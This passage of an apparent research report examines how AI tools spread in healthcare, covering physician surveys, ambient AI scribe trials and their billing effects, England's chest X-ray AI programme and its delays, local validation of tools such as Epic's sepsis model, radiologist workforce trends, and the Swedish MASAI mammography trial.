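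The August 2023 survey did not offer "unsure" as an answer, so its 38% counts only doctors who named a use for AI. Counted the same way, the share was 48% in November 2024 and 72% in January and February 2026. Growth sped up, from 10 points in the first 15 months to 24 points in the next 14. The previous edition, *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), reported 66% for 2024, but that figure also included the 18% who were unsure.

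The three surveys are not perfectly comparable, because in 2026 the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to include people who had answered only part of the questionnaire. Of the 1,692 doctors in the 2026 sample, 1,342 answered the question about use. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) correctly reports the 72% but gives the sample as 2,051 instead of 1,692.

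The average doctor reported 2.3 uses of AI in 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% reported, up from 13% in 2024. Doctors can do this with a general chatbot and no help from an employer, which may be why it grew so fast. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, while 28% used it to document visits and billing codes and 28% to summarise patients' charts. Doing any of these counts as using AI, and the AMA did not ask how often doctors did them.

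Comparing the two surveys shows how far a hospital's adoption can run ahead of its doctors' use.

| Task | Hospitals using AI for it, 2025 | Doctors using AI for it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | 73% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge summaries or instructions | 34% | 30% |
| Diagnosis | 55% (interpreting images) | 17% ("assistive diagnosis") |

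The hospital and doctor figures are not exactly comparable. The doctors' figure for discharge instructions also covers care plans and progress notes, and many of the doctors work in group or solo practices instead of hospitals. But most hospitals have bought scribes while most doctors do not yet use one, and differences in wording cannot explain all of that gap.

### AI that helps with diagnosis

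Diagnostic AI has been on the market longer than scribes, but its adoption is harder to measure because regulatory authorisations and insurance claims give very different pictures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 500 AI medical devices by 2023 and more than 1,000 by January 2025, which measures availability. To measure use, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created specifically for AI. Only two kinds of device had more than 10,000 claims, one for assessing coronary artery disease and the other for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes.

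Claims data miss much of this use, however, because most AI devices have no billing code of their own. If a hospital pays from its own budget for software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, no insurer receives a separate bill for it. In the 2025 hospital survey, 55% of hospitals said they used AI to help interpret medical images, and 73% of those got it only from suppliers other than their EHR company. The 55% figure probably overstates how much AI contributes to diagnosis, because a hospital that runs one tool on one type of scan counts the same as one that uses AI on every scan. Actual use in 2025 was somewhere between the levels shown by the claims and the survey, and neither source narrows that range much.

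The share of doctors using AI for diagnosis rose only from 12% in 2024 to 17% in 2026. These figures cover all specialties, so use could still be heavy among the minority who specialize in interpreting scans. But they show that most of the growth among doctors has been in paperwork and reading.

### Why scribes spread first

AI scribes mainly help the doctors who have to use them, by reducing their typing, whereas electronic records had doctors typing largely for other people's benefit. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of how the Cleveland Clinic introduced scribes, attributes their rapid uptake largely to demand from clinicians who wanted relief from documentation. The hospital still pays, so the costs and benefits fall on different parties, but its own staff are asking for the product.

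Before AI scribes existed, some hospitals already paid people to sit in on visits or listen remotely and write the notes. Hospitals considering an AI scribe were therefore often comparing it with a service they knew was useful and expensive. They had no such comparison for Watson for Oncology, because they had never paid for an outside adviser to rank cancer treatments.

An AI scribe also leaves the doctor in charge, because the doctor reads, corrects and signs each note it drafts, as they would with a human scribe's draft. Doctors can try it on one patient and turn it off for the next. A tool that flags possible tumours is more demanding to use, because the doctor has to decide whether to trust it over their own reading and may have to justify that decision later. An error in a note is usually easier to fix, since the doctor was in the room with the patient.

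The other common explanation is that scribes work mainly from the sound of the conversation and so need little connection to other software, while a sepsis model needs a steady supply of structured data from the patient's record. The hospital survey partly supports this. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from an independent developer, compared with 68% of those using predictive AI. Small, remote hospitals with federal "critical access" status were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but their use of generative AI was not significantly lower.

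But the choice of record system matters about as much for generative AI as for predictive AI, which suggests that integration is not much less important for generative AI. Hospitals that used Epic, the leading EHR supplier, were about 20 points more likely to have generative AI and about 21 points more likely to have predictive AI, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. Scribes also need an electronic record to put the finished note in, so HITECH contributed to their quick spread.

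### What the trials found

The first randomised trials of ambient scribes appeared in 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of three groups for two months. One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another received Nabla, and a control group worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

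The time saved was small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, writing time fell by 41 seconds per note with the AI scribe Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group. That 23-second difference would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes daily.

One reason is that doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, 33.5% for DAX and 29.5% for Nabla. The trial compared all doctors offered a scribe with all those not offered one, so the visits without a scribe dilute the effect. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, it would have cut the writing time for those notes by about 32%. That is an upper estimate of the saving if doctors used it for every patient, because they presumably chose the visits where it worked best.

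Doctors with either scribe also reported somewhat less burnout, exhaustion and mental workload, but these were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues concluded that larger trials were needed to confirm them. Doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety incident.

A University of Wisconsin trial with keener participants produced better results. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), a set of seminar slides, describes how the team randomly assigned 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to three waves. Each wave received an AI scribe from the company Abridge at a different time, so those still waiting were the comparison group. Participants had to be willing to use the scribe, complete training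 and see at least 20 patients a week. The median participant used it for about 71% of notes.

Healthcare providers using ambient AI spent about 20 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour day. The share reporting high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Xi (2026) noted in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did not improve significantly. Work outside normal hours also fell, but not significantly once the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations.

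Participants in both trials inevitably knew whether they had a scribe. This matters little for note-writing time, which the record system logs automatically, but it matters quite a lot for burnout, which people report themselves. People who volunteered for a scribe and received one may feel better partly because they got what they wanted.

Larger studies without random assignment point to similar savings. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five academic medical centres. Scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a drop of about 10%. Total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, which suggests clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks there, such as answering messages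 or checking test results. After-hours work did not change significantly in the main analysis, and clinicians with scribes saw about half a patient more per week.

Use was uneven here as well. Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32% of those with a scribe used it in at least half of their visits. That figure counts 452 people whose usage was unknown as light users, and the share was about 43% among those with usage data. The heavier users saved 27 minutes of documentation time and saw one extra patient a week, although people who find a scribe helpful will use it more.

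Doctors tend to perceive larger time savings from AI scribes than the software records. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at one medical group in which most participants reported saving hours every week outside clinic, but system logs for heavy users showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Burnout did not change significantly. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. It had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the trials.

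The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence that AI scribes save time as low certainty. Its best estimate is that they do, but the uncertainty range includes no effect and a slowdown. The studies also cover only a few commercial products.

Scribes probably save regular users time, typically ten or twenty minutes a day, and many doctors feel better for having one. But Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author of the five-centre study, said the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout", according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Doctors may value being able to look at the patient instead of a screen, even if they finish work at the same time. That would help explain why scribes have spread so fast while having little effect on the number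 of patients doctors see.

### What scribes do to billing

Commercial AI scribes cost between $99 and more than $600 per doctor per month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, a report on a cheaper alternative. Saving a salaried doctor ten minutes does not in itself bring in money, so hospitals have looked for other ways to recover the cost.

One financial benefit of AI scribes is higher billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Medicare prices doctors' work in relative value units, and doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more of these units a week than they otherwise would have. At 2025 Medicare rates, that is $3,044 a year per doctor, or about $254 a month. The five-centre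 study found a smaller gain of $167 a month. Either amount would pay for a cheap scribe but not an expensive one. Both studies used Medicare's rates, and private insurers often pay more, so hospitals' actual gains may be higher.

The San Francisco increase came partly from 0.8 more visits a week and partly from slightly higher billing for each visit. Insurers were no more likely to reject the claims. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher billing reflected more care, more accurate records of the same care, or "upcoding", which means billing for a more expensive service than the patient received. In comments collected for *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, several clinicians said that scribes did not help them see more patients but did help them record the details that insurers require.

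There is some evidence for the more innocent explanation, that the scribe improves documentation. The Wisconsin team had professional coders check how well 6,110 notes supported the diagnosis on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. This does not rule out upcoding, because the price of a visit depends on its level of complexity as well as on the diagnosis.

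The clearest savings so far come from replacing human scribes. At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as AI scribes spread to 556 people, and Afshar and Baumann put the savings at $4.4 million. A hospital that never employed scribes has to rely instead on higher billing, fewer resignations or extra visits, and insurers and patients pay for the higher billing.

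## What delays an AI tool after a hospital has decided to buy it?

A medical practice can try an ambient scribe by buying a few subscriptions. Software that reads X-rays takes longer to introduce because it has to work with the systems that store a hospital's scans, and it changes which patients' images doctors look at first. In the best-documented example, an English programme for AI in chest imaging, the first hospitals started using the tools at least four months later than planned, and about a third of the hospital groups were still not using them eighteen months after the planned start.

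### The English programme for chest X-rays

In the summer of 2023 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, launched the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund. The money was for 12 imaging networks, regional groups of hospitals that cooperate on scans. It was meant to bring AI for chest images to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. That is about £320,000 per trust.

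Most networks chose software that checks X-rays for signs of lung cancer and moves the most worrying images to the front of the queue. According to WYAAT's *Annalise AI training documents*, written for hospitals in Yorkshire, one widely chosen product labels possible abnormalities within a minute of the X-ray and sends a marked-up copy to the hospital's image store. Staff still make every decision, and the programme's rules required them to interpret the image themselves before checking the AI's reading.

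*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers the buying and preparation between March and September 2024. The researchers interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part, and the team studied three of them closely. One of the two that stayed out was having too much trouble with the project to make time for researchers, so the study may understate the difficulties.

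The plan was to sign contracts in November 2023 and start clinical use in December. The three networks studied closely did neither on time.

| | Contract signed | Tools in clinical use | Months from contract to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | November 2023 | December 2023 | 1 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 | 6 to 9 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 | 2 to 7 |
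| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 |

Contracts came four to ten months late. The three networks started a combined 29 months behind plan, measured to the first trust in each network that used the tool, and late contracts account for 20 of those months. Measured to the last trust, late contracts account for 20 of 37 months. Buying the software therefore caused more than half of the delay by either measure. Some of the rest reflects an unrealistic plan, since one month was unlikely to be enough to connect and check a new medical device and teach people to use it.

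The first trusts in the programme started using the tools in spring 2024. The number rose to 24 by November and 43 by June 2025. It had reached 64 by July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which reports an interview with the NHS England official in charge. That is about half of England's acute trusts, but the tools cover only about a third of the country's chest X-rays, partly because some networks used the software only for certain patients, such as adults over a set age or people referred by a family doctor.

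### Choosing a supplier and signing the contract

Suppliers had to pass a national check of regulatory compliance and cybersecurity before bidding. Each network then assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers (who take the images and sometimes interpret them), IT staff and others to score the bids. Networks received four to nine bids each, 6.6 on average. According to Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, quality counted for 40 to 80% of the score and price for 20 to 50%.

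Panel members had trouble evaluating the suppliers' bids. Some felt they did not know enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and others received so much technical documentation that they might have missed important details. Suppliers also did little to adapt their bids to local conditions. Some diagrams of how the software would connect to a hospital's systems did not match the systems the network had described. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own imaging software would have helped.

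Sixteen suppliers bid to the networks in the study, and only two won contracts. Hughes (2024) reported in *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* that six networks had picked the same company, Annalise.ai. In hindsight, ten panels did much the same work to reach nearly the same answer. But England had already tried choosing hospital software centrally, in the National Programme for IT, and hospitals had waited years for a product they had not picked. As a compromise, the fund let each network choose one tool for all its trusts, although some clinicians would have preferred a supplier they already knew.

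The losing suppliers then delayed the process. Every network heard from some of them. Some wanted feedback for their next bid, while others disputed the decision, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Several network managers had never dealt with this before. The problem came up repeatedly at the weekly national meetings, but NHS England could only offer advice, because the networks and trusts had to handle the disputes with their own lawyers and buying departments.

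Even when the choice of supplier was undisputed, a network could not sign a contract for its hospitals, because trusts are legally separate organisations. In some networks, one trust signed and the others agreed in a memorandum to adopt its contract, while in others each trust completed its own. Ramsay and colleagues estimate that these arrangements added several weeks.

### Connecting, approving and training

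A radiology department uses one system to manage appointments and reports and another to store and display images. The AI has to receive each new X-ray from these systems and send its result to the radiologist's screen. Trusts in the same network often had different systems, so engineers had to connect the AI separately at each one. One network had already standardised its software and could do the work once. Another used the fund as an opportunity to move all its trusts to a common system, which should make later AI tools easier to install but delayed this one.

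Each trust also had to approve the tool's handling of patient data and its clinical safety. The questions were similar everywhere, but trusts had their own forms and committees, and many could not or would not accept paperwork in another trust's format. Some committees met infrequently, so a finished application could wait a long time for the next meeting. One trust avoided this delay by having its clinical safety officer join a long project meeting and go through the hazard documents there.

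Training was fairly simple in comparison. In most networks the supplier taught a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. But one trust realised that staff did not log in to its imaging system individually, so it could not stop untrained people from seeing the AI's results. It decided to keep a written record of who had completed the training. That can work in a radiology department, but would be much harder in an emergency department, where far more people use the system and staff change more often.

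The fund also released money only after trusts submitted performance figures from before the AI arrived. Seven of the ten networks struggled with this because the figures came from separate databases that many trusts could not link automatically.

Delays depended considerably on who ran the project. Some trusts had a dedicated project manager to arrange meetings and chase approvals, while at others clinicians and IT staff did this on top of their usual jobs. In an interview about the study's second phase, the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the researcher Kevin Herbert said that using people without project experience had sometimes delayed the start of clinical use. He said the total cost of deployment was modest for a radiology department, although trusts had not recorded all of it. This suggests that trusts were mostly short of staff time, which is hard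 to add quickly even with a grant.

Some of this work was duplication, such as filling in a second safety form with the same answers, but some of it protected patients. For good reasons, many trusts also ran the software in "shadow mode" for a while, meaning that it analysed new X-rays while staff ignored the results.

### Why hospitals test an approved tool again

Regulatory approval shows that a tool worked on the patients in its supplier's evidence, but not how it will perform in another hospital, which may have different scanners, patients and ways of recording data. Retesting a tool on a hospital's own cases is called local validation, and it also happens outside Britain. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a pilot in which a clinic in Singapore did this, although the national regulator had already approved the software.

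A tool that works as advertised can still be less useful at one hospital than at another because fewer of the patients have the disease. In an English trial of chest X-ray software, 0.38% of patients at University College London Hospital had lung cancer, compared with 0.7% at the hospitals in Leicester and Nottingham (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). Suppose a tool flags 90% of cancers and 20% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 patients in London, it would flag 34 with cancer and 1,992 without, so about one flag in 59 would be right. In Leicester, it would flag 63 with cancer and 1,986 without, so about one in 33 would be right. London would have nearly twice as many false alarms per cancer found.

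Hospitals can also change the threshold at which a tool raises a flag. SHTG (2024), a Scottish body that assesses health technologies, reported that NHS Grampian had set its chest X-ray software to match the number of urgent CT scans it could provide, and to identify who needed one rather than who had cancer. As a result, the software may miss some abnormalities it could have caught. This was a reasonable choice for a hospital with few scanners, but other hospitals can't judge from Grampian's results how well the tool can work.

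The best-known warning about skipping local tests involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The electronic records company Epic included the model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays. They measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%.

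At the alert level used in the study, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The study covered a single health system, and results could be better or worse at hospitals with other patients or alert levels, which is a reason to test the model locally.

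Epic revised the model in 2022. According to STAT, the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which partly reflected what doctors already suspected, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Testing has also become common. Among American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% said they had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they had monitored it after installation, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a federal analysis. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at the supplier's figures.

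### What the English tools achieved

The second phase of the English evaluation examined what happened once staff were using the software. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to study three trusts closely and up to nine more in less depth. In the Nuffield Trust interview, the team said staff generally liked the tools and valued them as a second pair of eyes. Where the team could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that raised a high suspicion of cancer, and radiologists were more likely to report on suspected cancers within 24 hours than on less urgent images.

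The effects on patients were less clear. More people were called back for further tests at some trusts and fewer at others, and the researchers could not say why. Overall costs fell slightly and health improved slightly, so the tools were technically cost-effective, but Herbert called the health gain negligible. Results were better at trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity, which makes sense because reading an X-ray sooner helps little if the patient then waits weeks for the scan that confirms the diagnosis.

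A separate randomised trial, LungIMPACT, supports the same conclusion. It ran in five trusts between July 2023 and December 2024 and covered 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists reported sooner when the AI put abnormal images first, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for this group of patients. Eight of the ten networks in the English evaluation had bought their software partly to reorder the queue.

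The trial tested only prioritisation, not whether the software helps radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise miss, or whether it is useful for other jobs, such as spotting a misplaced feeding tube. The AI and the radiologist's report differed on 30.3% of X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those cases. Somebody has to deal with each disagreement, even if the queue moves faster.

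The government is more enthusiastic about the tools. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) credits them with faster results for more than four million people. It says that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously, but the earlier figure is for the most complex cases. Ramsay and colleagues had also warned that before-and-after figures would be unreliable, because some trusts changed how they reported X-rays at about the time the AI was introduced, and their backlogs began to shrink before it arrived.

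So it is hard to say how much the late start harmed patients. If a tool mainly speeds up reports without speeding up diagnosis, a year's delay does little harm. NICE, which advises the NHS on whether treatments and devices are worth their cost, had been cautious from the beginning. In 2023 it recommended paying for chest X-ray AI only from company, research or other non-core funds until there was more evidence, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays*.

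### The NASSS framework

Ramsay and colleagues organised their first study around the NASSS framework, which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017. The name stands for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability, the ways a health technology can fail or succeed once it is built. Users rate each of the framework's seven domains as simple, complicated or complex. Greenhalgh and colleagues argued that technologies that are complex in many domains rarely become part of ordinary care.

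| Domain | The English chest programme |
|---|---|
| The illness | Lung cancer is often found late, and most networks also wanted the software to find other conditions |
| The technology | Hospitals had different imaging systems, and buyers found it hard to compare products |
| The value of the product | NHS England wanted shorter waits, but there was little evidence that the tools led to earlier diagnosis |
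| The people who must accept it | Most staff were positive, some senior doctors worried about who would be accountable for a missed condition, and two networks had no plans to tell patients |
| The organisation | Some trusts had project managers and good data, and others had neither |
| The wider system | Pressure on the NHS led to the fund, but also left staff with little time to carry it out |
| Change over time | One supplier went bankrupt, and the trust using its tool had to stop |

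The framework is useful for finding problems before a project starts. A buyer who had gone through these domains in 2023 would probably have noticed that one month between contract and clinical use was too short. But the framework doesn't show how long a project will take or which domain matters most. The study is also weak evidence that the framework is right, because the researchers used its categories both to write their interview questions and to sort the answers.

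### Which hospitals fall behind

Much of the work of introducing an AI tool is the same for a small hospital as for a large one. Both need to read the contract, check the data protection, connect the software and test it, but the large hospital spreads that work over many more patients. A group of hospitals with one owner and one record system can do much of it once for all of them.

American adoption figures fit this explanation. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a health system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. Use was also more common at urban hospitals than at rural ones (81% versus 56%), and less common at small, remote critical access hospitals than at others (50% versus 80%).

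These are simple comparisons, so they don't show that joining a system would raise a hospital's use of AI by 49 points. Hospitals in systems also tend to be larger and richer. But the work of connecting and testing AI tools probably matters too. In 2025, critical access hospitals lagged similar hospitals in using predictive AI but not significantly in using generative AI, much of which they can buy ready to use.

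English networks got only part of the benefit of scale. They shared advice, documents and sometimes staff, but they did not own their trusts and could not impose a single contract or safety form. The fund also didn't choose the trusts best able to learn from the project. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, said he was surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the AI's effects, and that this had apparently played no part in deciding which sites got funding.

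### Is eighteen months slow?

The third network started using its tools in January 2025, about 18 months after the fund began, which is very quick compared with the forty years that electric motors took to spread through American factories. The share of acute trusts using the fund's tools passed 10% between spring and November 2024, and the government has promised another £20 million to reach every trust by 2029. If it keeps to that schedule, going from 10% to 90% will take four or five years, about as long as hybrid corn took in Iowa and much less than the eight years American hospitals needed for basic electronic records.

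But the 18 months cover only the last part of the process. When the fund began, the products already existed, the trusts had agreed to take part and the government was paying. The fund should be compared with similar projects, such as the NHS's digital image storage, which reached every acute hospital in about three years. After three years the AI fund had reached 64 of its 66 trusts, but it had set out to cover only half the country. The two projects moved at roughly similar speeds, although image storage required more new equipment because it replaced film.

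The delay also recurs with each new tool. A hospital that wants AI for chest X-rays, broken bones and prostate scans has to choose, connect and test each product, and may have to test it again when the supplier releases a new version. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* reports that hospitals have to redo even the financial case for a proven tool, because each trust treats patients slightly differently. It also notes that more than half of 31 published economic studies of radiology AI left out the cost of adoption, so buyers who rely on those studies will underestimate it.

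Later tools should go faster where the first one left behind a common imaging system, a standard safety form or staff who have done the work before. NHS England has been testing a platform designed for this kind of reuse in two imaging networks, through its *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*. Trusts remove patients' identities from their images and send them to the shared platform, where products from several suppliers analyse them. A hospital could then connect once instead of to every supplier, but it would still have to check each tool on its own patients and decide who acts on the results.

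## Do staff shortages speed up adoption or slow it down?

Hospitals that are short of radiologists have the most to gain from software that helps read scans, but the least time to choose, connect and test it. Some people expect shortages to speed up adoption because a tool that saves an hour is worth more when hours are scarce. According to *The AI frenzy in healthcare* (Lund, 2026), Swedish researchers and officials often make this case for AI as the population ages. Others expect shortages to slow adoption because overstretched staff don't have time to learn a new system, which was a problem at some trusts in the English chest X-ray programme.

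Whether a staff shortage speeds up or slows down adoption depends on how many hours a tool saves and how many it uses. Suppose a tool costs a hospital £15,000 a year, takes 300 staff hours to introduce and saves 500 in its first year. If an hour is worth £60, the net gain of 200 hours is worth £12,000 and the tool loses money. If a shortage raises the value of an hour to £100, the gain is worth £20,000 and the tool pays for itself. But if the tool saves only 200 hours, the hospital loses 100 hours overall, which does more harm in a short-staffed department. A shortage therefore strengthens the case for tools that clearly save time and weakens it for the rest. Even a tool that saves time overall takes staff hours to introduce before it saves any, while patients are waiting.

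### Hinton's forecast

Radiology is a good test because a famous forecast said it would soon need far fewer people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added, as quoted by Inside Story, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

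The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about how well software would read images from his advice about how many doctors to train. In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis and that radiologists would work with AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

The advice to stop training radiologists was the worse mistake. Training a British radiologist takes 5.8 years on average, so a country that stopped in 2016 would have received its last new specialists in about 2022. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 a recruitment platform counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had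 been open for more than 60 days. These counts are only a rough guide to vacancies, since one advertisement may cover several jobs and others may be for jobs already filled or withdrawn. Federal statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every radiology department in the UK replied. The NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists at the end of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier. The College estimates that the NHS needs another 2,313, a shortfall of 32%, and expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030. The College represents radiologists, and its shortfall is an estimate of need rather than a count of empty posts.

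Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists seems to have deterred few British doctors. Applicants per training place rose from about four in 2013 to eleven in 2025. But 38% of departments had a hiring freeze at some point in 2025, twice the share of a year earlier. The British shortage is therefore mostly a shortage of funded posts. Hospitals still have to get the scans read, and they spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff. A tool that noticeably cut that bill would be easy to justify.

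### Why hospitals still need radiologists

One explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. British consultants spend an estimated 48% of their time reporting scans, including while supervising trainees. Much of the rest goes to meetings about patients' treatment (16%), advising other doctors (10%) and other teaching. A 32% shortfall means that departments have 68% of the consultants they need, so to close the gap without hiring, they would have to do each piece of work in 32% less time. If AI speeds up only reporting, reporting time would have to fall by two-thirds.

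That limits what AI can do, but it doesn't explain why the number of radiologists rose. Halving reporting time would still free about a quarter of consultants' hours, and hospitals would need fewer consultants unless the workload grew.

American radiologists' caseloads did rise, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and England carried out 9% more complex scans, such as CT and MRI, in 2024/25 than in the previous year. There is little sign yet that AI has caused this growth by making scans cheaper to read and so increasing demand. The College attributes the growth to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines, screening programmes and doctors who are less willing to take risks. English emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, although the rate at which people visited them stayed about the same.

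So far, faster scanning may have mattered more. About a third of the departments that use AI to help take images said it had increased their workload, and the College suggests that faster scanners leave radiologists with more images to report. Reading the images then limits total output, however fast the other tasks become.

Hospitals also need a person to sign the report. The American public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Checking takes time even when the software is very accurate, because somebody has to find its rare mistakes. One radiologist told the College that AI slowed their stroke reporting, because it was often wrong and the report then had to explain why.

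But some tools save time while leaving the doctor in charge. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, saves 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image with a tool she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Meanwhile, the clinic has increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

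### Do short-staffed departments adopt more AI?

The UK figures don't show that places with larger staff shortages use more AI. Scotland and Northern Ireland have the same estimated shortfall, 28%, but every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI in radiology, compared with only 38% of Scottish health boards. These are small numbers of organisations, so the comparison only rules out a very strong link between shortages and adoption.

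In the UK, 75% of radiology departments use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, 73% said it had not changed their workload, 15% said it had increased it and 13% said it had reduced it. In Northern Ireland, no department head reported any effect on workload. These figures reflect department heads' impressions over a single year, and some tools were new, so the tools may still save time later. But a staff shortage doesn't make a tool more attractive if the tool doesn't save staff time.

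There is better evidence that shortages make improvements harder. Ninety-two percent of department heads said they had too little time to improve their services. Consultants' contracted time for teaching, research and similar work fell from about eight hours a week in 2015 to six in 2025. Departments can also save time without AI. Of those that gave more tasks to other staff or hired administrative help, 70% said it had raised productivity, compared with 28% of those that introduced AI.

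### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is the clearest case of AI reducing radiologists' work, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the others.

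*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gave the trial's first published results, a safety check on about the first 80,000 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The table gives the later results, with the first row from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the others from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026).

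| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
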